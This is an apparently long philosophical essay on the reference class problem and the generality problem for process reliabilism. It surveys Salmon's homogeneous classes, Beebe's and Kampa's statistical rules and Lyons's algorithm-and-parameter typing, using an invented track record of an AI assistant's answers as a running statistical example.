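Thorn argues, against Reichenbach, that one can often draw a conclusion from two overlapping classes. His method constructs a new class of pairs. For example, each pair could consist of a past answer about drug interactions and a past answer given with a document open, included only if both were correct or both were wrong. A new answer that is about drug interactions and was given with a document open can be paired with itself, and this pair belongs to the class because the same answer can't be both correct and wrong. By Thorn's definition, the class of pairs is more specific than either original class, so its rate of correctness takes priority over theirs.

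The record yields 6,000 pairs (20 × 300). In 3,705 of them both answers were correct (13 × 285), and in 105 both were wrong (7 × 15). Among the pairs that remain, the share of correct ones is 3,705 out of 3,810, or 97%. In general, if the two classes have rates *a* and *b*, the combined rate is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Loui gives the same formula as part of Kyburg's system and notes that using it is like assuming a kind of independence. The formula looks sensible in Thorn's own example. Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. 60% of residents of south-facing apartments own a car, as do 40% of third-floor residents. The formula gives Robert a probability of 0.5. John Smith also gets 0.5 if Madeira either helps or harms everyone who goes.

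The assistant's 97% is harder to accept because it is higher than either of the rates used to calculate it. Thorn counts this in the formula's favor, arguing that two rates above 50% should reinforce each other. In this record they shouldn't, because the assistant is right 92% of the time overall, and a subject in which it is right only 65% of the time is a reason for doubt. The formula raises the estimate anyway, because 65% is above 50%.

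The user can correct for this by using the overall rate. The odds of a correct answer are 13 to 7 for drug interactions, 19 to 1 with a document open, and 11.5 to 1 for the whole record. Multiplying the odds for the two classes and dividing by the overall odds gives about 3.07 to 1, or 75%. The user would act on Thorn's figure but not on the corrected one. The correction itself assumes that, among correct answers and among wrong answers, the subject is unrelated to whether a document was open. That could easily be false. An open document may help most with the questions the assistant gets wrong from memory, in which case 75% is too low.

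Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, describes a similar difficulty in medicine. A doctor may know what each of two drugs does alone, but not whether their effects will add up, cancel out or do harm in a patient who takes both. Devanesan concludes that without evidence about how the causes interact, no credence (degree of belief) is rational to adopt. This seems too strict, since he also says that a person who needs to act must have a credence to act on. But he is right that two separate rates don't determine the combined one. Any figure the user gives for her answer therefore depends partly on an assumption about how subject and document interact.

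### Alfred at the rodeo

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the gatecrasher case in a 1977 book on legal proof. In Bolinger's version, from *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, an event sold only 25 tickets but 500 people are in the stands. It is therefore 95% likely that Alfred, one of the crowd, did not pay, but it seems wrong to fine him on that evidence alone.

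Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, use a variant of Bolinger's example in which more is known about Alfred. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid. The crowd includes ten former scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 based on the whole crowd, 0.1 based on the former scouts and 0.33 based on the Canadians. Roth and Tolbert present this as a case in which the data don't favor one answer, because nobody has statistics on Canadian former scouts.

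These totals entail that Alfred paid. He is the only person in both groups, so if he hadn't paid, the nine scouts and two Canadians who did would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. The probability that he failed to pay is therefore 0, although each of the three classes gives a figure of at least 0.1.

The puzzle works as intended if 2,000 people attend and 20 pay, with the figures for scouts and Canadians unchanged. The three rates are still 0.99, 0.1 and 0.33. If Alfred paid, ten of the payers were neither scouts nor Canadians, and if he didn't, nine were, so he could have done either. With the original totals, anyone who picked the most relevant class and discarded the other two would have lost information needed to prove whether Alfred paid.

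Another of Roth and Tolbert's cases has a similar solution. The historian John Hope Franklin was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where nearly all the other black men in the building were attendants. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin did not. The proportion of attendants among men without a uniform was 0, so it was also 0 among black men without a uniform. She could have concluded that Franklin was not an attendant without a rule about whether race or clothing was more relevant.

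With 2,000 people and 20 payers, no such proof exists, but the three statistics together may still favor one answer. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* defends a "random-worlds" approach, whose basic idea is to treat every arrangement that fits the known statistics as equally likely. If Alfred paid, then one of the other nine scouts did not pay (nine possibilities), one of the other two Canadians paid (two possibilities), and the remaining ten payers came from the 1,988 people in neither group. If Alfred did not pay, then all the other scouts and Canadians paid, and the remaining nine payers came from the 1,988. The arrangements in which he paid outnumber those in which he did not by about 3,560 to 1.

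Those odds are remarkable for such small groups, but they depend on treating all arrangements as equally likely, and that assumption has its own reference class problem. Alfred may have arrived with the Canadian who climbed over the fence.

### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

People have usually regarded the reference class problem as a difficulty, often a fatal one, for frequentists such as Venn and Reichenbach. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it affects the other main interpretations of probability too. He thought that some versions of these interpretations, which he called "no-theory" theories, escape the problem, but only because they leave it unclear why probability should guide belief or action.

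On the classical interpretation, which goes back to Laplace, a probability is the number of favorable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. But one can divide the possibilities in different ways. Bas van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes cubes with edges up to one foot long. The probability that the next cube has an edge of at most half a foot is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. At the rodeo, someone could likewise count "Alfred paid" and "Alfred did not pay" as the two equal possibilities and arrive at 1/2 instead of 3,560 to 1.

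On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly evidence logically supports a hypothesis. The probability depends on which evidence is used, and logic alone doesn't seem to determine the measure either. Rudolf Carnap, the interpretation's leading defender, described a family of measures that differ in how fast observed frequencies outweigh an initial assumption of equal chances. Given only that two out of two answers of a certain kind were correct, the probability that the next one is correct is 0.75 on one of these measures and 0.6 on another.

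A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain outcome. Karl Popper ascribed propensities to repeatable conditions, but any actual set-up is an instance of many repeatable conditions. A single toss can be described as a toss of a coin, a toss of this coin, or a toss of this coin from this height. Some propensity theorists avoid choosing among such conditions by referring to the complete state of the world at the time. Then there is only one set-up, but it never recurs, so nobody can measure its tendency by repeating it.

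Subjectivists take probabilities to be degrees of belief. Radical subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti accept any degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability, so they do not need reference classes. But Devanesan points out that this allows someone to be 99% confident that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they are 1% confident that it won't. To rule this out, a subjectivist has to require that beliefs fit the evidence, including known frequencies, and then has to say which frequencies. Devanesan is criticizing Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors should treat a patient's risk as a degree of belief. If 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years, and one woman in it is diabetic, a smoker or an athlete, calling her risk a degree of belief does not tell her doctor whether to keep the estimate at 3%.

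Hájek's argument is strongest against subjectivists, because the constraint that would make their theory informative is a rule about frequencies. The cube factory is a looser parallel, since nobody has any statistics about the cubes. But as in John Smith's case, the probability depends on how one describes the case, and nothing in the case favors one description.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

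Hájek distinguishes a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is whether an event has one true probability, and what that could be if each reference class gives a different probability. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities someone should use when they have to form a belief or make a decision.

He solves the metaphysical problem by treating "What is the probability that John Smith will live to 61?" as an incomplete question. A frequentist can give the probability that Smith will live to 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. Given a different description, the probability will be different, and the two do not conflict. Similarly, a passenger walking along a train moves at three miles an hour relative to the carriage and eighty relative to the ground, and it would be a mistake to ask which is her true speed.

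Hájek takes conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of *A* given *B* as the probability of both divided by the probability of *B*. He has an independent reason for this, since the textbook ratio is undefined when *B* has probability zero. If a dart lands at random on a round board, the probability that it is in the upper half, given that it is exactly on the vertical midline, ought to be 1/2. But the probability of hitting the midline is zero, so the ratio is zero divided by zero.

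Suppes treated Jones's two chances of survival in much the same way, but the annuity company still had to quote a price. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem likewise remains. The requirement of total evidence doesn't solve it, because there are usually no statistics for the class defined by everything one knows about John Smith.

### Probabilities as model predictions

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, agrees that events have no true probabilities, but denies that the choice of a reference class is a problem. On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which requires someone to choose features of the situation and a model that turns them into a number. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Presumably they described her as a woman with a particular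 genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women, but other doctors might have described her differently.

Höltgen thinks Hájek's conditional probabilities still leave something out, because two mortality tables can both cover consumptive Englishmen aged 50 and give different figures. Hájek could reply that these are two estimates of the same conditional probability, and that at least one is wrong. That reply is convincing if the class is a definite group of people whom someone could count, but less so if it includes people not yet born.

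Since no probability is the true one, Höltgen evaluates predictions by their calibration. A set of predictions is calibrated if the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose someone had assigned 0.92 to each of the assistant's 1,000 answers. These predictions add up to 920, which is the number of correct answers. For the 20 answers about drug interactions, however, they add up to 18.4, and only 13 were correct. For the 300 answers with a document open, they add up to 276, and 285 were correct. Using 0.92 throughout is adequate for a company that wants to know how many errors to expect in total, but not for a hospital that asks only about drug interactions. Höltgen advises choosing a method that one expects to be calibrated on the sets one cares about.

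He also proves that calibration has practical value. In his example, getting wet without an umbrella is a loss of three units, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of one. If the probability of rain is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* with an umbrella and 3*p* without, so taking one is better whenever *p* is above 1/4. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above 1/4 and on the days below it, the total loss from following this rule will be exactly what the forecasts implied, even if no single day has a true probability of rain.

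This works well for a hospital that acts on thousands of answers, but it helps the user with one question about two medicines much less. She might ask for predictions that are calibrated both on drug interactions and on answers with a document open. One such method assigns 100% to the two answers in both classes, including hers, 61% to the other drug-interaction answers and 95% to the other answers with a document. Another assigns 50%, 67% and 95%. Both methods are calibrated on both classes, because their predictions add up to 13 for drug interactions and 285 for open documents. Yet the first gives her answer a 100% chance of being correct, and the second gives it 50%.

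Höltgen admits that single predictions are harder. When someone faces only a few serious decisions, such as a choice of treatment for breast cancer, he thinks we can't expect calibration on so small a set, and he suggests being more risk-averse. Good calibration in the past is still some reason to trust a method. If a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average over a whole population, his result implies that at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 would show an error below 0.05. But this only helps if the new case belongs to the same population as the sample, so the user still has to choose a class. Roth and Tolbert similarly argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people but remains for an individual.

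Höltgen's account therefore works best as an answer to the metaphysical problem. Someone who has to make a single decision may agree with him that there is no true probability to discover, but still not know which number to use.

### How the two problems differ

The reference class problem and the generality problem have the same structure. In both, a class that is too narrow leads to the single-case problem, and a class that is too broad leads to the no-distinction problem. But the two differ in ways that matter for any proposed rule, so a single solution may not work for both.

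A process reliabilist wants to rate a belief as justified or unjustified, perhaps with degrees in between. If every plausible type for Smith's belief about the maple had a success rate well above the standard for justification, it would hardly matter which type was relevant. Someone who wants to assign a probability to a belief doesn't have this leeway. An insurer who charges for a 5% risk when the right figure is 8% will lose money.

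The two problems also differ in which classes are candidates. Process types describe how a belief came about, while a reference class can use any property of the case. Suppose the assistant answers that the two medicines don't interact, and most pairs of medicines don't. The user should count that low rate of interaction in the answer's favor, even if it had no influence on how the assistant reached the answer. Reliabilists disagree about how strictly to limit process types to the causes of a belief. Comesaña's types include the content of the belief, and a reliabilist who also admits outward circumstances, as Loughrist does with the blizzard, gets closer to allowing any property.

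In the reference class problem, Reichenbach and Kyburg let the choice of class depend on which statistics the reasoner has, so a user with only two answers where the classes overlap has a reason to use a broader class. A shortage of data is no reason to choose a broader type in the generality problem, because according to reliabilism a belief can be justified by a process whose reliability nobody has measured. More data would not show which type is relevant either.

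Hájek's way out of the metaphysical problem is also much less attractive for a reliabilist. A probability can sensibly be relative to a description. But if Smith's belief is justified relative to "going by the look of maple leaves" and unjustified relative to "naming trees behind solid obstructions," the theory leaves open whether it is justified. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, reference classes, and single case "probabilities"*, separates choosing a class to predict an event from choosing one to explain it. The reliabilist is trying to explain why Smith's belief is justified and a lucky guess is not. An insurer can follow Höltgen's advice and use one table to set premiums and another to decide how much cash to hold, but it is harder to believe that Smith's belief stops being justified when someone becomes interested in a different class.

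## Choosing the broadest statistically uniform class

Despite these differences, philosophers have tried the same rule on both problems, which is to use the broadest class that has no parts with different success rates. Wesley Salmon proposed it in 1971 for choosing a reference class, and James Beebe adapted it in 2004 for choosing the relevant type of a belief-forming process.

### Salmon's homogeneous classes

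Reichenbach had advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that this advice pulls in two directions, since narrowing a class tends to make its statistics less reliable. He proposed narrowing a class only by features that make a difference. A feature *C* is statistically relevant to an outcome *B* within a class *A* if the rate of *B* among the members of *A* with that feature differs from the rate in *A* as a whole:

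P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*).

Salmon's example is the chance that a forty-two-year-old American steeplejack with advanced lung cancer will still be alive in ten years. His age, occupation and illness all affect the survival rate, so they belong in the description of the class. The description leaves out his blue eyes and even license plate number, which make no difference to the rate.

A class is homogeneous if no relevant feature divides it. Salmon counts only features that one can identify without knowing the outcome, a restriction he took from the mathematician Richard von Mises. In estimating how often an urn yields a red ball, for example, one may divide the draws by which hand drew the ball, but not by whether the ball was red. Salmon's rule is to "choose the broadest homogeneous reference class to which the single event belongs."

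Choosing the broadest homogeneous class seems to avoid both the no-distinction problem and the single-case problem. If a class mixes well-founded claims with badly founded ones, its parts should have different success rates, so it isn't homogeneous and the rule excludes it. The rule also prevents needless narrowing, because it selects a wider homogeneous class over a narrow one with the same success rate. Salmon preferred the wider class for a practical reason, which is that dividing a class by an irrelevant feature discards evidence about its rate for no benefit.

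Homogeneity has to depend on long-run success rates, not the counts in a particular record. The AI assistant in the invented record got 13 of its 20 checked answers about drug interactions right. No smaller group of those answers can have a success rate of exactly 13 in 20, so if homogeneity depended on the counts, any feature that divided the answers would be relevant, including the day of the week.

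### Beebe's two steps

Beebe's first step draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who thought that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) explains that Beebe requires all members of a relevant type to solve the same problem, by the same procedure, on the same kind of cognitive architecture (the same set of basic mental capacities). He ignores the physical parts because physically different systems can use the same procedure.

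The first step excludes many of the types that made Smith's belief about the maple tree hard to classify. "Vision" covers many problems and procedures, and "relying on leaf shape" doesn't specify how the viewer gets from the shape to the species. But the first step can't exclude "naming trees by this exact procedure on a Wednesday," because every member of that type still solves the same problem in the same way. Beebe therefore adds a second step, which selects the broadest homogeneous type among those that pass the first.

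The following example of the second step uses success rates from Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*. Suppose that a procedure for naming trees is right 80% of the time overall and 80% of the time on Wednesdays, but only 50% of the time at dusk. Smith uses it at dusk on a Wednesday. The procedure as a whole is not homogeneous, because its success rate is different at dusk. If no other factor changes the success rate at dusk, "using this procedure at dusk" is the relevant type, and the rate for Smith's belief is 50%. Adding Wednesday would narrow the type without changing the rate. The rate for a belief she forms in daylight isn't 80% either. If a fifth of all uses occur at dusk and the rest in daylight, the procedure must be right 87.5% of the time in daylight to average 80%.

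The rule depends heavily on which features are relevant. Beebe treats being a middle-aged man as irrelevant to the reliability of vision, as he does the day being Wednesday. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, points out that men and women could easily differ in how often they see correctly, because their social roles lead them to look at different things under different conditions. A person's sex would then be part of the relevant type, though it has nothing to do with how that person sees. Accounting for a deeper feature, such as the viewing conditions, might make sex irrelevant, but Adler doubts that anyone can identify the right deeper features without relying on background knowledge about what is lawful. He also asks how Beebe could exclude artificial classes that nobody would normally consider.

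### Why every true belief comes out perfectly reliable

Dutant and Olsson found an artificial class that ruins the rule. Suppose the rule selects a type *T* for a process that produced a true belief.

1. *T* is homogeneous, since otherwise the rule would not have selected it.
2. Let *T*+ be the part of *T* that contains all the processes that produced true beliefs, and no others. Its success rate is 1.
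3. *T*+ passes Beebe's first step, because all members of *T* solve the same problem in the same way.
4. If the success rate of *T* were below 1, *T*+ would have a different rate from *T*, and *T* would not be homogeneous.
5. So the success rate of *T* is 1.

By the same argument, the type of any process that produced a false belief has a success rate of 0. When a type contains both true and false beliefs, the broadest homogeneous classes inside it are the class of all its true beliefs and the class of all its false ones.

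Goldman had worried that Beebe's rule might sometimes fail to select any type. The proof shows that this failure is one horn of a dilemma. Suppose someone believes out of wishful thinking that he will get a job, and he does get it. Either the rule selects no type for his belief, or it selects a perfectly reliable one and the belief counts as justified.

The proof undermines the rule just as much for the assistant's record. If all 20 answers about drug interactions solve the same kind of problem in the same way, the rule puts the 13 correct answers in one type and the 7 wrong ones in another, with success rates of 100% and 0%. The new answer about the two medicines then gets 100% if it is correct and 0% if it is wrong, so the user would have to find out whether it is correct before she could look up how likely it is to be correct.

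### Attempts to block the proof

Dutant and Olsson considered several ways to save the rule. One is to count a feature as relevant only if it moves the success rate across the standard for reliability, since reliabilists only need to know whether a process is reliable enough. With a standard of 90%, the difference between medicine (85%) and drug interactions (65%) would no longer matter, because both rates are too low. But the correct answers about drug interactions still form a subclass with a rate of 100%, which meets the standard. Similarly, the 15 wrong answers among the 300 that the assistant gave with a document open have a rate of 0%, though the 300 together meet the standard at 95%. So every true belief still comes from a reliable type and every false one from an unreliable type.

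Another option is to ignore small differences. If only differences of at least 40 points count, the correct answers about drug interactions are too close to the average of 65% to matter. The wrong answers are 65 points below it, however, so the class still isn't homogeneous. In any class that contains both true and false beliefs, the true ones have a rate of 100% and the false ones 0%, so at least one group is 50 points or more from the average. Only a cutoff above 50 points would block the proof, and it would be far too coarse, because a class could count as homogeneous even if one half had a success rate of 95% and the other half 5%. Kampa adds that there seems to be no principled way to decide which differences are big enough.

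Salmon's own restriction, which Beebe left out when he adapted the rule, works better. It counts a feature only if one can identify it without knowing the outcome. This excludes "produced a true belief", so the proof fails at step 4.

Dutant and Olsson reply with a less careful Smith, who calls any tree with fairly large leaves a maple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her procedure is right 20% of the time overall but 90% of the time in the grove behind her house, where most such trees are maples. Being in the grove is a relevant feature, and one can identify it without knowing whether her belief is true. The amended rule therefore rates the belief she forms there at 90%, but the belief is still unjustified. If "surrounded by maples" seems too close to the outcome, one could instead use "where maples stood a few seconds ago" or "near DNA of a kind found only in maples." Excluding every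 feature that raises her chance of being right would also exclude good light, which Beebe wants to count.

Dutant and Olsson object that Salmon was answering a different question. He wanted the probability of a single event, which should take account of every relevant factor settled before the outcome. In unusually favorable circumstances, a belief can be careless even when it is very likely to be true. This seems right, and it makes the objection much less serious for a user than for a reliabilist. Someone who wants to bet on whether Smith is looking at a maple should consider the grove.

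A reliabilist could instead allow only natural kinds, the categories that appear in scientific laws. "Processes that produced true beliefs" is not a natural kind, and "processes near maples" may not be one either. But each science has its own categories. Conee and Feldman noted that a single act of recognizing a face is an electrochemical, an organic, a perceptual and a visual process. One could combine the categories of all the sciences, but a category that is half psychological and half neurological may not appear in any law. One could try to reduce everything to physics, but a purely physical description of a process has no obvious bearing on whether it leads to true beliefs. Alston preferred the categories of psychology, which is sensible, but the statistical rule doesn't justify that choice.

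### Kampa's repair

Kampa accepts the proof and adds that Beebe's rule has a version of the single-case problem. The type "inferring that one is writing this essay at noon on January 1" has only one member, so it can't be divided and is trivially homogeneous. If the belief is true, this type is perfectly reliable, but probably no interesting wider type is.

His solution is to admit a narrower type only if it involves a narrower problem, procedure or kind of cognitive architecture than the type that contains it. The date doesn't change any of these, so the type with only one member is not admissible. The relevant type is then the broadest admissible type that is homogeneous.

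Kampa illustrates this with a type that has exactly five members, three of which produced true beliefs and two false ones. Beebe's rule divides them into a group of three with a success rate of 1 and a group of two with a rate of 0. But if all five solve the same problem in the same way on the same architecture, Kampa's rule excludes both groups. The relevant type is then the whole class, and each of the five beliefs gets a rate of 0.6.

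His rule would also give sensible results for the assistant. It would not separate answers by day of the week or by whether they were correct. But it could separate answers the assistant read off a document from answers it gave without one, because reading and recalling are plausibly different procedures.

Kampa considers the objection that someone could describe the problem, the procedure and the architecture in so much detail that only one process fits. He answers that two people could still solve exactly the same problem in exactly the same way, so several processes could share even the most detailed type. He thinks a type that only ever has one member is a difficulty for theories that define reliability as an actual frequency, but not for theories that define it as a tendency.

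A more serious objection is that external conditions, such as light and fog, affect how reliable vision is but don't seem to change the problem a viewer is solving, the procedure she uses or her cognitive architecture. Kampa's rule would then put clear and foggy views in the same type, although a clear view gives better justification.

He replies that a problem is defined partly by its inputs. Cognitive scientists describe the problem a system solves as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the inputs depend on the environment. Suppose Smith sees a duck on a pond in sunshine, while Jones sees one in fog. Both correctly conclude that there is a duck on the pond, but they solved different problems because they received different visual inputs. Their beliefs can therefore belong to types with different success rates.

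This reply handles only conditions that affect the viewer's input. A white vase under a red lamp can look exactly like a red vase in ordinary light. Since the inputs are the same, Kampa's rule can't put the two cases in different types. Some reliabilists may be happy with that result, because the viewer can't tell the cases apart either, but external conditions then matter less than his duck example suggests.

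Tolly (2019) argues in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that the repair fails on either of two readings. On one, it sorts processes into types that are far too narrow, and on the other, it doesn't clarify at all what reliabilism implies about justification.

Kampa's treatment of inputs shows how easily such a dilemma can arise. He counts one problem as narrower than another if its inputs are a subset of the other's. In the example with five processes, suppose the three true beliefs came from inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, and the two false ones from *d* and *e*. Solving the problem for *a*, *b* and *c* is then narrower than solving it for all five. Kampa's definition admits this type, and its success rate is 1, so the trivialization proof works again.

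To prevent this, Kampa would have to say that some differences between inputs don't create a new problem. He suggests that inputs could be only as fine-grained as the viewer's concepts, so that someone without the concept of mauve receives purple. But a viewer with a rich set of concepts could still receive a different input almost every time. Anyone proposing a stricter rule would have to explain why sunshine and fog create different problems but two slightly different angles do not.

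Dutant and Olsson had seen a similar gap in Beebe's first step. When Smith looks at the maple, she is identifying the species of a tree she can see, identifying the species of that particular tree, and finding out whether there are maples nearby. Beebe assumes that exactly one of these is the problem she is solving. He can't avoid the choice by allowing combined problems and procedures, such as "using this procedure or that one," because vision as a whole would then pass his first step as a single procedure for solving a single enormous problem.

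The statistical approach doesn't solve the generality problem, because it needs an independent account of when two processes solve the same problem in the same way. A reliabilist who had such an account might not need the statistics. Jack Lyons, for instance, later proposed typing a process by its complete algorithm and the psychological variables that affect it. PhilArchive's guide to the literature still treats it as an open question whether any of the proposed solutions works.

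### Uniform classes in a track record

Salmon's rule remains useful to someone who only wants a probability, although perfectly homogeneous classes may be rare. A determinist would say that a class is homogeneous only if all its members have the outcome or none do, because in any mixed class some prior cause separates the members that have the outcome from those that don't. Salmon disagreed, citing radioactive atoms. A certain share of them decay in a given time, and there is no known way to tell in advance which will.

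An AI assistant that always gives the same answer to the same question differs from a radioactive atom because its answers to any exact wording are all correct or all wrong, as long as the facts don't change. Salmon's restriction allows dividing the answers by wording, since one can do this without knowing which are correct. A class that mixes correct and wrong answers can't be homogeneous, so the assistant's ideal reference classes all have a reliability of 0 or 1.

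In practice, Salmon expected people to settle for less. He calls a class epistemically homogeneous if we know or suspect that it has different parts but don't know which feature separates them. It is practically homogeneous if we know the feature but checking it would take too much trouble. The resulting advice is to divide a class when we can identify a feature that makes a difference, and otherwise to leave it alone.

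The user who asked about two medicines can apply this to the assistant's record. The assistant got 30 of its 200 medical answers wrong, including 7 of the 20 about drug interactions. If drug interactions were no harder than the rest of medicine, a random 20 of the 200 answers would include 7 or more wrong ones only 1.6% of the time. That is a fair reason to treat drug interactions separately, provided she had the subject in mind beforehand. If she had searched through a hundred irrelevant features, one or two would probably have looked as striking by chance.

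The evidence for dividing the drug-interaction answers again, by whether a document was open, is much weaker, because only two of the 20 were given with one open. She has some reason to expect a difference, since across all subjects the assistant was right 95% of the time with a document open and 91% of the time (635 of 700) without one.

She might also worry that two homogeneous classes could compete. Dutant and Olsson show that there need not be a single broadest homogeneous class. They use four cases, which could be four of the assistant's answers.

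| | Searched the web | Did not search |
|---|---|---|
| Document open | Correct | Correct |
| No document | Correct | Wrong |

For one of the four answers, the assistant both had a document open and searched the web. That answer belongs to two homogeneous classes, the answers with a document open and the answers with a search. Neither class contains the other, and the only class here that contains both is the class of all four answers, which is not homogeneous.

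This conflict is harmless because both classes have a success rate of 100%. Two overlapping homogeneous classes almost always must have the same rate, because their overlap is part of each class and so must share the rate of each. Salmon found an exception in which the overlap has no long-run rate. Suppose that red comes up on a quarter of the prime-numbered draws from an urn and on three quarters of the even-numbered ones, with no further pattern in either series. Only the second draw belongs to both series, since 2 is the only even prime. The rule then gives that draw a probability of both 1/4 and 3/4.

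The user's case differs because the assistant could answer any number of questions about drug interactions with a document open, so that overlap has a long-run rate, though she doesn't know it. If 65% and 95% are close to the true rates for the two classes, at least one of the classes must have parts with different rates. At least one figure is therefore an average over answers that differ in a way she already knows about, so she shouldn't ask which of the two is right for her answer. Neither she nor the assistant's developer can hope to remove every such difference. Statisticians therefore have a more attainable goal, multicalibration, which requires predictions to match the observed rates only in a chosen collection of classes.

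## Choosing the class by how the answer was produced

The statistical rule left reliabilists without an account of when two beliefs come from the same procedure. Several of them have looked for one in psychology. They put two beliefs in the same class if the same mental process produced both.

### One function or many

Alston thought critics had overlooked that whenever someone forms a belief, a mental habit responds to certain features of the situation and ignores the rest. He called this habit a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that assigns an output to each input. When Smith sees the maple, her mind might respond to the shape of the leaves, the texture of the bark or the outline of the whole tree. Only one of these functions is psychologically real on a given occasion, and the relevant type consists of all the beliefs that function would produce. The day of the week doesn't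 help define the type because Smith's mind doesn't respond to it.

Alston treated inference the same way. Suppose Sam believes that John will come to the party if he is well, and that John is well, and concludes that John will come. Sam may have followed a valid rule, or he may have a careless habit of drawing such conclusions from any set of beliefs that includes an "if." Both would lead him to the same conclusion here, but only the rule is reliable. One could find out which he used by giving him other arguments, some with the same valid form and some without it. Alston admitted that his solution requires a fact about which function produced the belief. If there is no such fact, he wrote, reliabilists "may as well pack their bags and go home."

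Conee and Feldman reply that there are too many such facts. Suppose Smith responded to the shape of the leaves. A narrow function leads from exactly that shape to the belief that a maple is near. A wider one leads from a range of similar shapes to the same belief, and an even wider one leads from many shapes to beliefs about maples, oaks and elms. Smith used all three functions when she recognized the tree. Similarly, a pot of water boiling at sea level is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and all three descriptions are physically real.

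One solution is always to use the narrowest function, and Alston sometimes assumed that functions are "maximally specific." Conee and Feldman respond with an example. Smith and Jones each look at an elm leaf, which has a particular number of tiny notches around its edge, a look that only elms have. Smith knows what elms look like and recognizes the leaf. Jones has decided, for no reason, that the magic number for elms is nine and that a tree's number is its notch count divided by six. He counts 54 notches, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm.

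Only an elm would present either of them with exactly that input. "This input leading by these steps to the belief that an elm is present" is therefore a perfectly reliable type, whether the steps are Smith's or Jones's, and Jones's belief is as well justified as hers. His method would fail on other leaves, but the narrowest type doesn't include any other leaves. Jones's process counts as unreliable only under a type broad enough to include cases in which his numerology leads him to a false belief.

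Another option is to use whichever type appears in the best psychological explanation of the belief. Ralph Baergen drew on David Marr's theory of vision, in which the mind sorts objects into rough categories before finer ones. This would explain why Feldman's viewer was better justified in believing "animal" than "mountain goat." Conee and Feldman point out that the order is sometimes reversed, since a person can recognize a whale at a glance and be less well justified in believing that it is a mammal. They also doubt that any belief has a single best explanation, because which explanation is best depends on what one wants it for.

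### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), tries to find a type between these extremes. He defines it by the complete algorithm that produced the belief, together with the values of the general psychological variables that affected how the algorithm ran. He calls these variables parameters.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. To multiply 23 by 14, for example, one can look up the answer in a large table, start at zero and add 23 fourteen times, or use the school method of working out 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230 and adding them. Each method gives 322, but they are three different processes.

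Lyons argues that psychologists already classify mental processes this way. They distinguish reading a word aloud by recognizing the whole word from reading it by converting letters into sounds, but none of them thinks that recognizing a ukulele takes a different process from recognizing a candle. To stop a critic from splitting any algorithm by its inputs, with one process for dogs and another for cats, Lyons looks at the underlying mechanism. If any brain damage that destroyed a person's ability to recognize dogs by sight would also destroy the ability to recognize cats, the two abilities don't involve distinct algorithms.

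Types defined by algorithm alone are too broad, because a drunk person may reason by the same steps as a sober one. Adding parameters makes the types narrower. These include attention, mood, the contrast of an image, the number of distractions, and how closely an object matches a stored template. A variable counts as a parameter only if a psychological law describes its effect on the algorithm. Attention presumably meets this condition, while the day of the week does not. The truth of the resulting belief isn't a parameter either, because it has no influence on how the mind reached the belief, so the argument that defeated Beebe's rule doesn't apply here.

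Smith's belief about the maple then belongs to a type such as visual recognition of natural objects, with a certain image contrast, size on the retina and familiarity with the species. The window is irrelevant unless the glass is frosted or stained. This scheme also separates the two people looking at the elm, because Smith used ordinary visual recognition, while Jones used a piece of arithmetic that would usually fail if he applied it to other trees. In the whale case, Lyons counts the level of a category as only one parameter among many, so he doesn't have to rate every broad judgment above every narrow one.

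The scheme has some uncomfortable results. Suppose someone "multiplies" two numbers by adding them. Among positive whole numbers, she gets only 2 × 2 right. Lyons says her belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is unjustified because the type is adding, which is a very unreliable way to multiply. That seems correct. But suppose a birdwatcher uses one algorithm for all birds and, without knowing it, is much more accurate with some species than with others. If no parameter differs between the species, the scheme counts all her identifications as equally justified. Some reliabilists, including Bishop, disagree.

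Lyons replies that a lasting difference in accuracy usually reflects a difference in parameters. A birdwatcher might use seven features to identify blue jays and only two to identify crows. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what psychologists will find. If they find no such difference, her good and bad identifications stay in the same class.

Lyons also disagrees with Alston about inference. Suppose people test an argument by trying for a few tenths of a second to imagine its premises true and its conclusion false, and accept the argument if they can't. The argument's logical form makes no difference to this process. A valid inference and a fallacious one can therefore belong to the same type and be equally justified, whereas Alston would assign them to different functions if the person was following different rules. Lyons accepts that a fallacious inference can be justified,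 arguing that if a reliable process can yield a justified false belief, it can also yield a justified conclusion from an invalid inference.

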